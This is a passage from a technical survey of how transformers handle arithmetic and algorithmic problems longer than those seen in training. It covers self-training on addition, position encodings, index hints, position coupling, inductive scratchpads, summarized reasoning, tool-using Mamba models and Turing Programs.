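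Addition did not improve when the longer task was to copy the first of the two numbers, so training on longer inputs is not enough by itself. Cai and colleagues found that addition and the longer task relied on more similar attention heads (the units within a layer that each calculate their own attention weights) at points in training when the ability to handle longer inputs transferred better to addition. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that addition reuses mechanisms the model developed for the longer task.

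The effect varied widely among five models that differed only in their starting weights, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. With this method, the limit is therefore the length of the related task, and someone still has to supply correct examples of that length.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues extended the range much further without supplying correct answers to the longer problems. They trained their 14-million-parameter model on 2 million reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they added those answers to its training data, including the wrong ones. After more training, it answered 18-digit sums, and the process repeated with one more digit each round. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

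By then, the model had trained on sums of nearly that length and only had to generalize by one digit at a time, which is not length generalization in the usual sense. As training went on, it could generalize by several digits at once, which allowed larger jumps between rounds.

Wrong answers can become training data for the next round, a danger Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. When the model added numbers in their normal order, starting from sums of up to 10 digits, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, as NanoGPT's had been, so the researchers discarded answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in their batch. The model then stayed above 98% accuracy for numbers of up to 70 digits.

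Multiplication needed a stricter filter. The researchers started with numbers of up to five digits and lengthened one of the two numbers at a time. With no filter, accuracy on multiplying two six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven rounds. They then trained five models from different starting weights and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers they kept were correct. Combining this filter with the length filter brought the models to near-perfect accuracy on nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached ten digits in 19 rounds, but the researchers used results on test problems to set its pace, which requires known answers.

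A few mistakes in the data do not necessarily compound. When Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong answers, the model tolerated them up to a point, and it tolerated more after 20 rounds than after 5. It tended to memorize its mistakes on particular sums while still improving on longer ones.

The method can start only if the model can already solve problems slightly longer than those it was trained on. Lee and colleagues report that models trained to multiply without intermediate steps generalize too poorly for this, but models trained to write out the steps generalize well enough to start. The method also needs new problems that are only slightly harder than the last ones. These are easy to produce when difficulty depends on the number of digits, but most problems in mathematics or ordinary language have no such simple measure of difficulty.

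## Position encodings and the layout of the steps

In many of the parity and addition failures described so far, the model used the wrong token rather than calculating badly. A transformer finds tokens partly through its position encoding, so the encoding may determine whether a scratchpad works on longer problems. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared four position encodings against using none.

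### Five ways to handle position

The encodings differ in how position enters the scores from which attention calculates its weights.

| Scheme | How it marks position | What happens beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Adds a vector for position 1, 2, 3 and so on to each token's vector | A learned version has no vector to add. A version built from sines and cosines has one, but the network never trained on it |
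| T5 relative | Adds a learned number to the score, depending on the distance between the tokens | Long distances share numbers, so many new distances reuse a trained one |
| ALiBi | Subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance | The penalty keeps growing at the same rate |
| Rotary | Rotates the vectors used for the score by an angle proportional to position, so that position affects the score only through distance | The rotation still works, but it produces combinations of angles that are new to the network |
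| None | Adds nothing | Any sense of position that the network has developed by itself may fail |

In the T5 scheme, each distance below 16 has its own number, distances of 40 to 45 share one, and all distances of 128 or more share another. ALiBi uses a different penalty in each attention head. With eight heads, the penalty lowers the attention score of a token 40 places back by 20 in the first head, so the token gets almost no attention there, but by only 0.16 in the last.

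A decoder-only transformer with no position encoding can still compute positions, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the token that marks the start of the text gets a weight of 1/20 at position 20 and 1/40 at position 40. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that the first layer can recover the position from this weight and that later layers can use it to calculate distances between tokens. When they trained such models, the attention patterns most resembled those of models with the T5 scheme.

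### Testing at twice the training length

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and parity. For the eight tasks they generated themselves, training problems had lengths of 1 to 20 and test problems had lengths up to 40. Most models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer problems, the models without a position encoding ranked first on average, followed closely by those with the T5 scheme. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary and absolute encodings did poorly.

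An average rank doesn't show how far any model got beyond its training length. For addition, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) puts the length reached at only 1.125 times the training length, which would be nine digits after training on eight.

In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. At other delays, models without a position encoding did best, and models with rotary encoding, which they note is the industry standard for large language models, did worst. The context stayed at 256 tokens throughout, so these failures came from unfamiliar distances and not from unfamiliar positions.

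Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on code, in pieces of up to 1,024 tokens. This table gives their perplexity on files of 2,250 to 2,500 tokens, where lower is better:

| Tokens of context | No encoding | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,400 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 155 |
| 1,800 | 30 | 14 | 670 |

When they fine-tuned these larger models on the original tasks, the choice of encoding made no difference, since the problems were much shorter than 1,024 tokens. The ranking may therefore be weak evidence about pretrained models on problems that fit easily within their training context.

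Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers with nine position encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. Different tasks needed different encodings. Some models could identify the more common of two symbols in very long strings, but no encoding enabled them to add much longer binary numbers.

### Switching parts of the scratchpad on and off

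To find out whether a scratchpad makes the encoding unimportant, Kazemnejad and colleagues divided each step into five parts. For 53726 + 1917, the first step looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input to the step | The digits 6 and 7 |
| Computation | (6 + 7 + carry) % 10 = 13 % 10 |
| Output | 3 |
| Variable update | The carry becomes 13 // 10 = 1 |
| Remaining input | 5 3 7 2 + 1 9 1 |

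The symbol % gives the remainder of a division and // gives the whole-number part. The researchers trained models with different combinations of these parts on addition, parity, sorting, polynomials and other mathematical tasks. Because scratchpads make the text much longer, the researchers lowered the maximum training length from 20 to 8 to avoid running out of memory.

The scratchpad helped only on addition, whatever the encoding or format. It may have helped there because the addition scratchpad starts with the units, so the model doesn't have to work out all the carries at once. The best combination of scratchpad parts varied with the task and the encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues concluded that a scratchpad is not a reliable way to handle longer problems, that its format matters a great deal, and that the model still needs a suitable encoding.

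The remaining input repeats digits that are already in the problem, so the model can attend to either copy. On addition with all five parts, models with no position encoding or the T5 scheme attended to both nearby and distant tokens and did best. ALiBi models attended mostly to nearby tokens, while rotary and absolute models spread their attention more evenly.

A preference for nearby tokens can still work well with some scratchpads. Liu and colleagues combined this preference with a scratchpad and got transformers to handle longer inputs on simple automata, including one equivalent to parity. They also shifted the positions at random during training, so that training covered every position used in the test. This helped, but the models still made errors, and padding had likewise helped only partly in Anil and colleagues' experiments. Turing Programs, a later scratchpad format, use a stricter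 preference for nearby tokens called Hard-ALiBi.

A badly designed scratchpad can make a model less accurate. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained models to find the most common symbol in a string. The models did this well on strings much longer than those in training, but became less accurate when they had to write out steps that would seem natural to a person.

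### Index hints

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose that a transformer is likely to handle longer problems if a short program in a language called RASP-L can solve the task at every length. Each line of RASP-L corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the text. Ordinary addition needs this kind of arithmetic to match each digit of one number with the corresponding digit of the other.

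When a model copies a string in which every symbol is different, for example, it can find the last symbol it wrote and copy the one that follows. Models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 different symbols perfectly, but failed at that length when the strings contained only two distinct symbols. T5 had similarly lost track of its position among repeated digits.

Index hints make addition more like the easier kind of copying by labelling each column with a letter. With zeros in front and the answer reversed, 147 + 255 = 402 becomes:

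`a0b1c4d7+a0b2c5d5=d2c0b4a0`

After writing `c`, the model can find the digits it needs, 4 and 5, by looking for the earlier `c`s. The first letter is chosen at random for each training example from a longer alphabet, so the model learns all the letters and their order even from short sums. A longer sum then uses a longer run of familiar letters. Later theoretical work explains more generally why such marker tokens help.

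With hints and reversed answers, most models trained on sums of somewhat more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column. Models without hints failed on sums only slightly longer than those in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also added hints to a parity scratchpad, which lists the label of each 1 and the parity so far. With this scratchpad, most models trained on strings of more than 35 bits solved 50-bit strings.

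Zhou, Alon and colleagues got further by combining hints and reversed answers with an encoding called FIRE. FIRE scales the distance between two tokens to a value between 0 and 1, so a longer text doesn't produce larger values, and a small network turns the result into an adjustment to the tokens' attention score. The researchers also skipped position numbers at random during training, which exposed the model to larger ones. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, their best model got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Models with the other encodings they tested, or with no encoding, became noticeably less accurate beyond 60 digits. This contradicts the idea that having no encoding is generally best.

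However, that result came from the best of ten runs. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Errors were about equally common with and without carries. When models trained on ten-digit sums failed at eleven digits, they often summed digits next to the correct ones, so the main difficulty was again finding the right digits.

### Position coupling

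Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the letters as well as the digits. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, put the same information into the position encoding. Digits in the same column get the same position number:

| Token | 1 | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 5 | 5 | = | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
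| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The answer is written in reverse, with an extra zero for a possible final carry. The starting number, 6 here, is chosen at random during training so that the model learns a vector for every position it may use later.

To write the 4 in the answer, the model needs the two hundreds digits, 1 and 2, which share position 6. It also needs any carry from the tens column. As with NanoGPT's reversed answers, it can work this out from the tens column itself, whose tokens (4, 5 and the 0 already in the answer) share position 7. Cho and colleagues found that in a trained model with one layer and two attention heads, one head attended to the digits to be added and the other to the tokens that show whether there is a carry.

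They also prove that such a small transformer can add very long numbers. If each token's vector has d entries, with d at least 21, the numbers can have up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 41, this is 4,094 digits. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

One-layer models trained on sums of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits, the longest that their position vectors allowed. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits reached that accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits. From each training run, the researchers kept the version that did best on a separate set of 200-digit sums, so choosing the model required some long examples with known answers.

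McLeish and colleagues independently developed a similar method called Abacus embeddings. The table gives its result as listed in *Position as Probability* (2025).

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, learned absolute positions | Up to just over 40 | 50 | Perfect in most runs |
| Index hints with FIRE | Up to 40 | 100 | Over 98% in the best of ten runs |
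| Abacus embeddings | Up to 20 | 100 | 97.9% |
| Position coupling | Up to 30 | 200 | Median over 95% |

The studies use different models and report results differently, so the rows are not a strict ranking. When Cho and colleagues ran their own test of index hints, training models on up to 30 digits, the models did not succeed beyond 50 digits and failed completely from 70.

None of these models used a scratchpad, so models can generalize to adding much longer numbers without one if the answer is in a convenient order and labels or positions mark which digits belong together. However, reversing the answer does some of what a scratchpad does, and the researchers had to know how addition works to assign the labels or positions.

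### Adding many numbers

Matching columns is not enough when the number of numbers also grows. To write the units digit of a sum of 30 numbers directly, a model has to combine 30 digits at once. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, had the model write a running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96, the text is:

`057+048+096=000>750>501>102`

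The totals are reversed, so they stand for 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each token has two position numbers. One marks the column, as before, and the other marks which numbers to add:

| Second position number | Next number | Total so far | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| 2 | 48 | 57 | 105 |
| 3 | 96 | 105 | 201 |

The researchers trained models on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. They tested the scratchpad and the coupled positions separately and together:

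| Positions | Without scratchpad | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| No encoding or FIRE | Failed outside the training range | Barely managed 13 numbers of 12 digits |
| Coupled | Failed outside the training range | Solved many sums of 30 numbers of 30 digits |

With both, a two-layer model had a median accuracy of at least 90% for every combination of up to 30 numbers and up to 30 digits. The standard six-layer model reached at least 67.8%. An answer counted only if the whole scratchpad was right, and the longest scratchpads have 1,023 tokens. If errors were independent, 90% accuracy on those would require the model to get about 99.99% of the tokens right.

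The scratchpad limits each step to adding two numbers, and the model uses the coupled positions to find the right digits. The attention patterns fit this explanation. On sums of eleven numbers, a model without a scratchpad attended to eleven digits at once, while a model with both a scratchpad and coupled positions attended to a small, fixed number of tokens.

The combination also worked on parity, with the same scratchpad as Anil and colleagues used. When each bit shared a position number with its running parity, the final answer was almost always right for strings of up to 100 bits. With the scratchpad and either no position encoding or FIRE, models did well only up to about 35 bits.

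For multiplication, the model multiplies one number by each digit of the other and then adds up the results. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, models with a scratchpad and three sets of coupled positions could multiply a number of up to 20 digits by one of up to 15, with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Cho and colleagues note that the scratchpad and the position coupling both have to be designed for each task, largely by intuition, and that the method doesn't apply when the structure of a task is unknown.

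### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication seems to require information from distant positions only because researchers write the numbers in a line. Wei arranges two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one bit from each number. At every step, the products move diagonally toward the first column, where they add up and carries pass from one cell to the next. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbors.

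Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies the same rule to every cell repeatedly, on numbers of two to six bits. It had only 321 parameters, yet it made no mistakes when tested on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. This supports the view that a good layout can make a hard task easy.

But the same grid did not help transformers. Wei tested transformers with and without position encodings, and Mamba, a network that processes its input in sequence. All learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger grids, where they had to apply the step repeatedly. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, whose weights change with the size of the grid. He concludes that the layout has to suit the network, and his results are evidence against the idea that layout alone decides the outcome.

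The transformers in this comparison had only 6,625 parameters and updated a whole grid at once instead of writing tokens, so the result may not apply to larger models or to scratchpads. The setup also made the task considerably easier for the cellular automaton. The grid already contained all the products of single bits, training supplied the correct next state for each step, and the software rounded every cell to a whole number after each update, which stopped small errors from building up.

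## Inductive scratchpads

Index hints and coupled positions help a model find the right digits in a long text. Another approach hides the earlier steps, so the model works only from the question and its latest result. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues developed this approach in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* after finding that a model trained on correct, complete scratchpads can still fail when a problem takes more steps than the training problems did, even if the input isn't any longer.

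### The cycle task

In their cycle task, the model reads a list of arrows between named points, called nodes, and must say whether the arrows lead from one given node to another. The nodes either form a single cycle, so the answer is yes (1), or two separate cycles with one of the given nodes in each, so the answer is no (0). Here is a small example with six arrows and a question about a and t:

`x>q;t>n;a>x;y>t;q>a;n>y;a?t;`

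The arrows from a lead to x, then to q, then back to a. They never reach t, so the answer is 0.

Abbe and colleagues chose cycles because a model had been able to use a shortcut on random graphs. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 arrows, a transformer that wrote no steps got about 80% of the answers right. It seemed to be checking whether any arrow left the first node and any arrow entered the second, a rule that alone gets about 82% right. On graphs made of cycles, where every node has one arrow in and one out, the same model did no better than guessing, even when the two nodes were only two steps apart.

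Without a scratchpad, a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the cycle task within 100,000 training steps when each of the two cycles had seven or more nodes. A scratchpad that lists the nodes in the order visited made the task easy to learn.

The researchers then changed the number of steps while keeping 24 nodes and 24 arrows in every graph:

| | Connected | Not connected | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
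| Training | One cycle of 24, nodes 6 apart | Cycles of 6 and 18, starting in the smaller one | 6 |
| Test | One cycle of 24, nodes 12 apart | Two cycles of 12 | 12 |

The model with the ordinary scratchpad soon made no mistakes on graphs like those in training, but it failed on the test graphs. Every training example took exactly six steps, so a rule of always stopping after six steps would have fit the training data. The model also used a learned vector for each position in the text, and steps 7 to 12 fell at positions that never occurred in training. This may have contributed to the failure.

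### Globality

To explain why written steps make such tasks learnable, Abbe and colleagues define the globality of a task. It is the smallest number of tokens one must consult to learn anything about the answer, given a count of how often each token appears in the input. More exactly, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ.

X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the token counts, Y for the answer, n for the input length and c for any constant. I is mutual information, which is zero when the tokens and counts give no information about the answer. The condition rules out clues that become vanishingly weak as the input grows.

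If the two cycles have 12 nodes each, any 11 arrows look the same whether the graph has one cycle or two, because 11 arrows can't close a cycle of 12. The globality is therefore at least 12, and it grows with the size of the cycles.

The parity of k chosen bits in a string at least twice as long has globality k. Knowing k − 1 of the bits doesn't help, since the last one can still make the answer odd or even. When the running parity is written out, each new entry depends on two tokens, the previous parity and the next bit, so the globality is 2 however many bits there are. With this scratchpad, a small transformer readily learned the parity of the first 200 bits in a string of 400.

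The parity of a whole string is a special case because the number of ones determines the answer. The theory therefore predicts that some transformers can learn it directly, which fits Anil and colleagues' finding that their models counted the ones. Those models still failed on longer strings. Low globality, such as the ordinary cycle scratchpad's value of 3, suggests that a model can learn a task, but not that the method it learns will work for more steps.

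Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn a task only if its globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on a variant of the cycle task in which the graph has either one cycle or three, under assumptions that include bidirectional attention. The proof also covers models that can write any text before answering, if the training loss depends only on the answer. In this setting, extra tokens don't help unless the model is also trained on what to write in them.

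Easier examples can help, however. When the training data also included smaller cycles, the model began to learn the seven-node version within 30,000 steps. This is consistent with the theory, because adding easy problems lowers the globality of the training data as a whole.

### Reading only the question and the last state

Following a path, like many algorithms, means applying one rule again and again. If Q is the question, s[k] the state after k steps and g the rule, then

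s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1]),

and the first state comes from the question alone. An ordinary scratchpad can record such a process, but nothing prevents the model from using older states or learning how many there usually are. An inductive scratchpad hides them.

For the six-arrow example, the two forms look almost the same:

| Form | Trace |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | `a>x>q>a;0` |
| Inductive | `a#x#q#a;0` |

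In the inductive form, a special token separates the question from the first state, and `#` separates the states. The important difference is in what the model can see, besides the question, as it writes each state:

| State to write | Steps visible, ordinary | Steps visible, inductive |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | None | None |
| `x` | `a` | `a` |
| `q` | `a>x` | `x` |
| `a;0` | `a>x>q` | `q` |

At the last step, the arrow from q leads back to a, where the path began, so the model writes 0 and stops. This output depends only on the question and q, not on how many steps came before.

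To enforce this, a mask blocks attention to every finished state except the latest, and the software renumbers the positions so that this state always comes directly after the question. As a result, the model's input has the same layout at the twelfth step as at the second.

Hiding the older tokens is not quite enough, because a token's internal vectors contain information from the tokens it attended to. If the vectors for q were computed while x was visible, they could still pass on information about x. During training, each state except the last therefore appears twice, once as text to predict and once as context for the next state. The second copy can't attend to older states and doesn't count toward the loss. When the trained model generates text, the software has to either recompute each finished state's vectors without attention to older states or store two versions of them.

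A relative position encoding would not have the same effect. It would treat neighboring states alike, but the question would get farther away with every step, and information from old states could still pass from layer to layer.

With the inductive scratchpad, the model trained on six-step paths could follow twelve-step paths in the 24-node graphs. The two forms of scratchpad contain nearly the same text, so this comparison is good evidence that the mask and the renumbering caused the improvement, though it doesn't separate their effects.

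Anil and colleagues had to know the algorithm to hide distractor tokens, but the inductive mask works without that knowledge once the text consists of states. The mask leaves the whole question visible, so the model still has to find the relevant part. This is easy in the cycle task, where the model can search for the one arrow that starts at q. It is harder with the bits of a string or the digits of a number, which have no names to search for.

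### Parity and addition

For parity, Abbe and colleagues therefore put the bits at random places in a longer string, with blanks in between. The string 011001 might become `_01_10_0__1_`. Each state gives the position of a bit (counting from 0), its value and the parity so far:

`[1]0,0#[2]1,1#[4]1,0#[5]0,0#[7]0,0#[10]1,1#[12]_,1`

The final state marks the end of the string and repeats the answer, 1. The position numbers work somewhat like index hints, but the model has to produce them itself by finding the next place that isn't blank.

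One of the two addition formats also uses random spaces and position numbers. The other shifts the digits, so that the model never has to search for them. For 38 + 75, its states are:

| First number | Second number | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bm$38` | `rt$75` | `$wdpz` | 0 |
| `8bm$3` | `5rt$7` | `3$wdp` | 1 |
| `38bm$` | `75rt$` | `13$wd` | 1 |
| – | – | `113$wd` | – |

The letters are random filler, and a dollar sign marks the start of each number and the end of the answer. At each step, the last character of each number moves to the front, so the next two digits to add are always at the right ends of the numbers. The new digit of the answer enters on the left and pushes out a filler letter. Each state contains everything required to compute the next one, so the mask can hide the original question too.

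The researchers trained ten small models from different random seeds for each format, each with about 10 million parameters:

| Task and format | Longest in training | Longest solved, depending on seed | Most the layout can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, random spaces | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits | 60 bits |
| Addition, random spaces | 10 digits | 18 to 20 digits | 30 digits |
| Addition, shifts | 4 digits | 26 to 30 digits | 30 digits |

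Parity results were reliable at 50 bits but varied from seed to seed at 55. The addition models were also sensitive to dropout and weight decay settings.

These gains depend on changing the input. Blanks or filler take up the unused places, so a four-digit sum in the shift format is as long as a 30-digit one. Training therefore covers every position, and the test problems have more digits and steps but no more text in the question. Abbe and colleagues call such padding unavoidable with the absolute position encoding they used. They expect that a relative encoding and pretraining would reduce the need for it, but they did not test this. Someone also has to divide the task into states that each contain all the information required for the next step. This is straightforward for a program loop that updates a few variables, but not for every problem.

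The results for parity and addition also don't show how much the mask contributed, because the spaces, position numbers and shifts may have helped too. As indirect evidence that the mask mattered, Abbe and colleagues note that Shen and colleagues used a similar shrinking format without a mask and generalized only from 10 digits to 12 or 13.

Their paper lists these results beside those of earlier methods, but the comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. The studies used different models, input formats and tests. For parity, the table compares a 10-million-parameter model trained from scratch with Anil and colleagues' pretrained 128-billion-parameter model. For addition, it lists Zhou, Alon and colleagues' method as going from 40 digits to 65, which was the median run, although their best run reached 100. The ranking also depends on whether progress is measured by the ratio of the lengths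 or by the number of digits added. Going from 4 digits to 26 multiplies the length by 6.5 and adds 22 digits, while going from 40 to 65 multiplies it by only 1.6 but adds 25.

### Reasoning with summaries

A model can also keep its text short by summarizing its work from time to time and continuing from the summary. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) tested this on Sudoku in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. They trained small transformers to imitate a solver that picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries the lowest one, and goes back to an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction. The solver's full trace for a hard puzzle can be millions of tokens long, with most of them about choices it later abandoned.

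In the summarized version, the model writes about 512 tokens of the trace, then a summary containing the puzzle's original digits and the choices still in force. The next segment starts from the summary alone. The summary serves as the state in an inductive scratchpad, but the model takes many steps between states.

A six-layer model with 19 million parameters learned the task well with summaries. Without summaries, a model of the same size trained on traces of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on puzzles with traces well within that length. An eight-layer model could learn from the full history and did well almost up to the training limit. But models without summaries failed on puzzles with traces much longer than those in training.

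Brösamle and Eckstein then trained a larger model, with 85 million parameters, on summarized traces from puzzles whose full traces have at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, whose full traces have between 1.1 and 9.5 million tokens, at least 250 times as many as any training puzzle. If any single mistake spoiled a solution and mistakes were independent, solving 92 of the hardest puzzles would require an error rate below one per ten million tokens.

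| Longest trace in training (tokens) | Random puzzles solved | Hardest 100 solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 99.34% | 69 |
| 4,096 | 99.96% | 92 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 91 |
| 16,384 | 99.95% | 94 |

Every Sudoku has 81 cells, so the summary of a hard puzzle is about as long as that of an easy one. Brösamle and Eckstein call the result constant-space generalization and consider it much easier to achieve than ordinary length generalization. In long addition, by contrast, the state gets longer as the numbers do. The summaries also add text, and the summarized version of the training set with the longest traces had 38% more tokens in total.

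They also prove that a transformer that writes summaries can simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. The context this requires grows with the memory the machine uses, not with the number of steps it takes. As with position coupling, the proof doesn't show that training will find suitable weights.

The Sudoku solver determines exactly what each summary should contain, whereas *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trains a model that reasons in ordinary language to decide this for itself. The software clears the context after each fixed-size chunk of reasoning, keeping only the question and a short piece of text from the end of the chunk. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to include what it will need in that text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason for up to 96,000 tokens, scored 49% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school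 students. This suggests that a model can learn to write a useful state when no one has defined one, although a contest score doesn't show whether it follows a procedure correctly for longer than it did in training.

The state can also be an internal representation instead of text. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a language model learns to update its representation of the question at each step, so its context stays the same size. On versions of Anil and colleagues' two tasks with up to 100 updates, this model generalized to longer problems better than one that wrote a chain of thought.

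### Fixed memory and external tools

State space models, such as Mamba, have a fixed-size memory that they update after each token, much as older recurrent networks do. The computation needed for each token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text. However, *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can't by itself solve tasks in which the number of possible answers keeps growing.

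The argument is simplest for a model that never chooses tokens at random. Once it has read the question, everything it writes depends only on the contents of its memory, so the number of different answers it can give is at most the number of possible memory contents. A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible contents, which is fewer than the possible sums of two 302-digit numbers. A larger memory raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Writing out steps doesn't remove it either, because the model keeps only as much of those steps as its memory can hold. An inductive scratchpad avoids the problem by keeping the whole question visible.

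In their arithmetic experiments, Malach and colleagues instead let the model look up tokens with a tool that stores the question and the text the model has written. The model can place pointers in this text, move them one token at a time and read the token at each pointer. To add two numbers, it moves a pointer along each number and reads one digit from each per step. The researchers trained models on correct command sequences and counted an answer as right only if the model reproduced the whole procedure.

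The table compares Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, at the greatest length where each scored above 5%. The logic task is to work out the output of a network of AND and OR operations, using a search command instead of pointers.

| Task | Longest in training | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 20 digits, 79% |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 14 digits, 12% |
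| Logic network | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes, 98% | 1,000 nodes, 5% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 disks, 49% | 8 disks, 100% |

Mamba, trained on 5-digit addition, made no mistakes on sums of up to 1,000 digits, the longest length tested, while the transformers failed on sums much longer than those in training. Without the tool, or with only one call to it before the answer, there was little or no length generalization.

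Results were weaker on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three rods. However, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095 moves, compared with 255 for 8. The table shows the best of ten seeds for both models.

Limiting how much of the text a model can attend to may not be enough by itself. Malach and colleagues also tested a transformer whose attention reaches back only a fixed number of tokens, and it multiplied numbers of at most 20 digits, with 33% accuracy. Unlike an inductive scratchpad, such a window doesn't line up with the steps of the procedure, and information from older tokens can still pass through the layers.

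The arithmetic models learned from commands that a program had written for a known algorithm. In a more realistic test, Malach and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia to fix a bug by passing a variable through a chain of Python functions. The training programs had up to 16 functions, and some of the training examples came from an existing coding agent, a language model that runs commands to edit software. When both models imitated this agent, Pythia did better than Mamba on small programs and fixed the bug in more than 90% of them. Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, but only when its training examples alternated between running the code and editing it. When it learned to print all the files first and then write every change at once, it failed on large programs.

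## Turing Programs

An inductive scratchpad lets a model ignore earlier steps, but its designer has to find a suitable state for each new task. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proposed a single scratchpad format for any algorithm, based on the Turing machine. Each line copies the previous one with a small local change.

### A copy with one small change

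A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table of rules determines what happens next:

δ(q, a) = (a′, D, q′)

When a Turing machine in state q reads symbol a, it writes a′, moves its head one cell in direction D (left or right) and enters state q′. Turing machines can carry out any algorithm a computer can, given enough tape and time. Each step changes only the state, the head's position and the symbol in one cell, so if someone writes out the whole tape after every step, consecutive lines are almost identical.

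In the experiments on addition, the text for 4324 + 139 looks like this:

| Text | Calculation |
|---|---|
| `4324+139` | None yet |
| `432e+13j(1,3)` | 4 + 9 = 13: write 3, carry 1 |
| `43c+1d(0,63)` | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6: write 6, carry 0 |
| `4d+b(0,463)` | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4: write 4, carry 0 |
| `e+^(0,4463)` | 4 + 0 = 4: write 4, carry 0 |
| `4463` | Copy the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the two digits being added, and `^` marks a number with no digits left. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far.

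The model gets from `432e` to `43c` by copying the 4 and the 3, changing the 2 to `c` because a letter follows it, and dropping the `e`. The rule for this change involves only neighboring tokens, so it is the same for numbers of any length. Hou and colleagues explain in a conference poster that only the copying depends on length.

The addition format of Nye and colleagues was much like the Turing Programs format and also recopied the remaining digits on every line, so the new format alone is unlikely to explain the better results. Hou and colleagues also trained on much longer numbers and used a position encoding designed for copying.

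### Hard-ALiBi

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) had introduced this encoding, Hard-ALiBi, in *Repeat After Me*, a study of copying. Instead of ALiBi's gradual penalty for distance, it gives some attention heads a sharp cutoff. A head with window m can attend only to the last m tokens, including the current one, and gets no information about their order. The remaining heads can attend to the whole text and get no position information.

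Together, the two kinds of head can copy by lookup. If the model is copying `7 3 9 3 5` and has written `7 3`, the last token alone doesn't determine what comes next, because the string contains two 3s. But `7 3` occurs only once, and 9 follows it. The heads with short windows let each position store the few tokens before it. A head without a window can then find the position whose stored tokens match the ones just written, however far back it is.

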